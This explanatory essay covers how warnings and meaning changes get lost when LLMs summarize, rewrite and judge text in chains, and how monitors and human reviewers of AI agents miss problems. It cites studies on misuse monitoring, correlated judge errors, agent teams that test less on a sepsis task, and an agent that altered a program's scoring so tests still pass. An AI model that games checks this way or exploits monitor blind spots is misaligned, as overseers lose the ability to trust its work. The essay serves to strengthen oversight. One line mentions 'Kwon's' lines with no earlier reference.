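A person normally has to read a novel to check a summary of it. Looking for a cheaper method, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, split each book into short passages and had a version of GPT-3 summarize each one. The model then summarized groups of these summaries, repeating the process until a single summary covered the whole book. At each step, human raters compared the new summary only with the text the model had just received. Collecting ratings from people who had read entire books would have cost over 50 times as much per item.

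This shortcut lets errors through. In one scene of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the main character for her hand, and the rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance. The model was given only the short passage and reported a marriage proposal. At the next level, the proposal would be part of the input, so if a summary repeated it, a rater would have to count that summary as accurate.

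Errors from every level added up, and whole books scored well below any single step. On average, the best model's summaries were much worse than those written by people, though just over 5 percent scored 6 out of 7.

Summarizing in levels keeps the number of rewrites low. If each summary is an eighth as long as its input, three levels reduce a book of 128,000 tokens to 250. A running summary updated every 2,000 tokens would need 64 updates, and a detail from the first chapter would have to survive nearly all of them. But summarizing in levels can miss a pattern spread thinly across the text. As Wu and colleagues note, small signs of resentment may each be too minor for a chapter summary even when resentment is a main theme of the book.

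*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic adapted the method to look for misuse of its models. One model call reduces each interaction, which may contain hundreds of thousands of tokens, to a few hundred. Another combines many of these summaries, usually from one user, into a report that cites representative interactions. The report can reveal harms that no single interaction shows. For example, one request to click a button might be part of a software test, but thousands of them might be a scheme to defraud advertisers.

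The company's staff compared summaries of single interactions with the originals and judged 96 percent of them accurate enough and 98 percent complete enough for deciding whether there was harm. At that rate of completeness, a report based on 300 summaries would include about six with serious gaps. The quality of the combined reports was harder to measure.

Reviewers read the report first. If they agreed that it pointed to a violation, they opened the cited interactions and a random sample of others. This exposes false alarms well but is much worse at catching harms that the summaries missed, because reviewers would not open the original interactions if the report showed no sign of trouble.

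### Three rewrites before a judge

A longer pipeline might have one model draft a report, others revise and summarize it, and a final model judge whether it contains a serious problem. The following figures are illustrative. Suppose the draft contains a warning that survives each of three rewrites with probability 0.9, and that the judge notices 95 percent of the warnings that reach it. The chance that the judge notices the warning is:

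0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 0.69

Out of 100 warnings, about 73 reach the judge, which detects 69. If the judge read the original drafts, it would detect 95. Improving the judge would barely help, since even a perfect one could detect only 73. For the same judge to detect 90, each rewrite would have to preserve 98.2 percent of the warnings. The data-processing inequality implies that no later rewrite can recover lost evidence from the text alone.

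The comparison assumes that the judge reads the original and the summary equally well. If the original were thousands of pages long and the judge detected only 60 percent of the warnings in it, the summary would be the better choice. Summarizing makes sense when the judge would detect more warnings by reading the summary than by reading the original, even though the summary leaves some out.

The calculation also assumes that a warning that has survived one rewrite is as likely as any other to survive the next. That may be too pessimistic. Suppose 90 percent of warnings are so prominent that no model drops them, and the rest disappear in the first rewrite. Then 90 out of 100 reach the judge, however many rewrites follow.

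It may also be too optimistic. One model might change "Do not use below 5°C" to "Best used above 5°C". The warning is still there, but the next model is more likely to cut it as a minor detail, and the judge is less likely to recognize it as a warning.

A pipeline can avoid much of this loss by giving the final model the original text. In *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of opinions about AI risk, two models from different companies summarized what each podcast speaker had said. A third model compared both summaries with the full transcript, judged whether they were faithful and complete, and wrote the final version. The final version could therefore include points that both summaries had missed.

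### When models make the same mistakes

Shared weaknesses do more harm in a panel of judges than in a chain of rewrites. In a chain, a warning must survive every rewrite, so fewer warnings are lost if the models all tend to drop the same ones. In a panel, one judge may be enough to flag a problem, so judges that miss the same problems add little. If two judges each miss 10 percent of problems, together they miss 1 percent when their misses are independent and 10 percent when they miss exactly the same ones.

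*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they tended to give the same wrong answer. This was more common among accurate models and among models from the same developer. A stronger judge may therefore be more accurate than a weak one, but its errors may also be more similar to those of the model it is checking.

The effect is large in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), which put legal questions to 15 models. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. Yet for 98.4 percent of questions, at least one model was right.

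A vote discards a lone correct answer, but a system could instead send every disagreement to a person. That would give the person a chance to correct nearly all the errors, though with 15 models, at least one might disagree with the rest on a great many questions, including easy ones.

Using models from different companies helps somewhat. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) recommends it because models from the same family share biases, so their agreement means less. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) paired 15 open models from five families and found that errors were less correlated across families, but both models in a pair could still accept the same false claim, which a check for disagreement would miss.

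### A changed word in a reworded passage

Even a judge that has the source may approve a change in meaning if the rest of the text has changed too. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, tested this by planting one change in each of 80 short passages, such as replacing "some streams" with "all streams" or "roughly 1.5 percent" with "exactly 1.5 percent". In one condition, this was the only difference from the source. In another, Gemma 4 31B, a Google model, reworded the other sentences and copied the altered sentence exactly.

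Four models then judged whether each altered passage preserved the meaning of the source. The models should have rejected every passage. In a third condition, they judged the same reworded passages using a checklist that included qualifications, frequency, scope and claims about causes. The table shows how many altered passages each judge wrongly approved, out of those for which it gave a usable verdict.

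| Judge | Only the planted change | Rest of passage reworded | Reworded, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 | 61 of 77 | 19 of 80 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 | 0 of 77 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 | 60 of 77 | 1 of 78 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 | 27 of 78 | 0 of 78 |

For passages with a verdict in both conditions, rewording raised false approval by 23 to 60 percentage points. No judge rejected a reworded passage after approving the version with only the planted change. The checklist then lowered false approval by 24 to 76 points.

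Some judges identified the change and approved the text anyway. When "We often mistake familiarity for understanding" became "We always mistake familiarity for understanding", DeepSeek rejected the text if this was the only change. It approved the text if it was also reworded, and called the difference a "minor" shift. With the checklist, it rejected the same reworded text. Without a clear standard, it seems to have accepted the text because the general message was close enough.

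In the example with three rewrites, the judge noticed 95 percent of warnings however much the surrounding text had changed. Kaliutau's results suggest that this rate would not stay constant. DeepSeek rejected 84 percent of the planted changes when they were the only changes, but only 22 percent when the surrounding text had also been reworded, although the altered sentence was the same in both cases.

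The experiment has important limits. One annotator selected the changes, and one model did all the rewording. Gemma was the most lenient judge of its own rewrites, but it was also the most lenient before the rewording, so this does not establish that it favoured its own text. The passages were deliberately difficult, so the rates do not show how often such changes occur in ordinary editing.

A review of 24 rewrites found that 20 may have changed the meaning further. The increase in false approval therefore measures the effect of the whole rewrite, not just the new wording around the altered sentence. In one passage, the next sentence gave an exception to the new "always", which made its meaning less clear.

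These extra changes also make the checklist's effect harder to interpret. The checklist told judges to reject any passage that added or dropped a claim, so they may have rejected some passages for reasons unrelated to the planted change. The test also didn't include complete paraphrases known to be faithful. Its only acceptable version of each passage was the source with a new heading, and GLM with the checklist rejected eight of these 77 versions. A judge that rejected every reworded passage would be useless to an editor, but it would have scored perfectly on the altered passages.

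### Teams that check less

Dividing work among several agents can leave none of them responsible for checking the result. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose which goal to favour.

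With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's programs caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and 36 with Opus 4.7, but only about 1 with Sonnet 4.6. On another task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. Testing a single agent is therefore a poor way to predict how a team of the same agents will behave.

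The teams ran the complete program on real data less often, so they found fewer dangerous results, and they were less likely to fix the ones they found. On the sepsis task, these three differences statistically accounted for 84 percent of the gap. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, after research on bystanders who fail to act because others are present. The explanation fits the news task less well, because there the same behaviour consistently accounted for part of the gap in only one of the five models.

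Adding reviewers did not reliably help. The team tried reviews by separate reviewers, by fellow programmers and by the manager, then repeated all three with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. A shared chat helped only some models. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change any part of it, and to have the manager write the safety requirements at the start.

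These agents were dividing up a programming job rather than rewriting a text, and all of them were Claude models. But a revision pipeline can divide responsibility in a similar way. If one model improves the prose and another summarizes it, each can do its job well and a warning can still be lost. The results suggest making one model responsible for checking the final text against the original and letting it send the text back.

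### When more readers help

Several passes are most useful when they bring in different information. Two readers who each start from the source can catch different errors, but the second reader in a chain has only what the first one kept. An external signal, such as a test result or a measurement, can expose a mistake that all the models share.

More passes also let a system reserve closer review for difficult or risky cases. In *Tiered Agentic Oversight* (2025), a design for healthcare, agents review the work of others at the same level or below and pass such cases upward, sometimes to a human clinician. The agents often asked for a clinician when they were more confident, so a rule that sent only low-confidence cases to people would have missed many of these cases.

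Several passes can also find what a single pass cannot. Anthropic's system detects suspicious patterns of use only because it combines many interactions, and its reviewers can follow the citations back to the text. The danger of repeated rewriting is therefore a better reason to give each model access to the source than to have only one model look at a document.

### Comparing with the source

The most direct safeguard is to compare the final text with the original. Several small edits may each look harmless when compared only with the previous version, even if together they change "may reduce pain" to "reduces pain".

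Returning to the source also helps while the text is still changing. Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, had Llama 3.1 models summarize legal documents and novels of more than 100,000 tokens by summarizing sections and then merging the summaries. At each merge, some versions of the system added source passages to the summaries or replaced the summaries with them. One of these versions got the best score on nearly every automatic measure.

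Copying important sentences word for word and placing them next to the summaries came first most often. Asking the model to cite its own sources worked least well, because the model had trouble citing accurately. Some measures compare the output directly with the source, which probably favours versions that replace summaries with source passages. The experiment does not show how often a human reader would be misled.

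A comparison with the source also needs a clear standard. Kaliutau's judges always had the full source, but they made far fewer errors when the checklist specified what to look for.

### Keeping originals and showing differences

These comparisons require the original, as does repairing a suddenly corrupted document. But a person or model given a huge archive may still miss the passage that matters.

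Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, worked on this problem for software agents. In one example, an agent changes how a program scores answers, from requiring an exact match to accepting similar meanings. All the existing tests still pass, but the scores now mean something else. They used an ordinary program, not a language model, to split the record of the agent's work into pieces, keep each piece's wording and location, and link related pieces.

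Across eight models, monitors given this organized record usually identified important decisions and located the evidence better than monitors given only the original context, but no score on the tasks from real interactions was above 0.61 out of 1. The design is promising because the layer between the record and the monitor selects and arranges text without rewriting it.

Highlighting the differences between two versions helps when an editor has changed only a few words, because a person can see at once that "roughly" has become "exactly". But after a full rewrite, nearly everything is highlighted. In Kaliutau's reworded passages, typically only 19 percent of the text outside the altered sentence still matched the source in sequence. An earlier test of his included word-by-word comparisons, but the checklist reduced false approvals more.

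A clearer display can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied people checking the work of an agent that operates a computer. When shown the agent's steps and summaries of them, people missed small errors that had large effects. With a new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, people found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy hardly changed. Developers should therefore test such displays by counting the errors people find.

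### Carrying qualifications separately

A system can also keep the limits on a claim outside the prose that models rewrite. For a medical report, a record might contain the claim "the drug lowers blood pressure", its certainty ("may"), its scope ("adults under 60") and the page it came from. An ordinary program would copy this record from step to step and show it to the judge next to the final text. *Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) similarly recommends attaching a claim's verification status as structured data, because models may approve risky actions when this status is lost.

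The copying must bypass the rewriting models, which dropped many of Kwon's labelled lines too.

If a model misses a warning when it extracts the claims into the record, exact copying will preserve the omission at every later step. If the extraction finds 95 percent of warnings and the judge detects 95 percent of those, the judge detects about 90 percent overall, whether the prose goes through three rewrites or thirty. That is better than 69 percent, but worse than the 95 percent a judge would detect by reading the original equally well.

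The summary may also contradict the record by making a stronger claim. A person who reads only the summary will see only that claim, so the judge must compare the summary with the record and send the summary back when they disagree.

### Testing the whole pipeline

A developer can measure these losses by planting known warnings and qualifications in documents, sending the documents through the whole pipeline, and counting how many of the planted items the final judge detects. An end-to-end test avoids assuming that the steps are independent, which would be necessary if the developer tested each step separately and multiplied the results. The test also needs faithful rewrites, to measure how often the judge rejects acceptable text.

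Planted examples reveal only the kinds of loss that the developer thought of. To look for others, people can compare a random sample of all approved texts with their originals. If 1 percent of approved texts have lost something serious, a sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance of containing at least one of them (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰), though the reviewers still have to recognize the loss.
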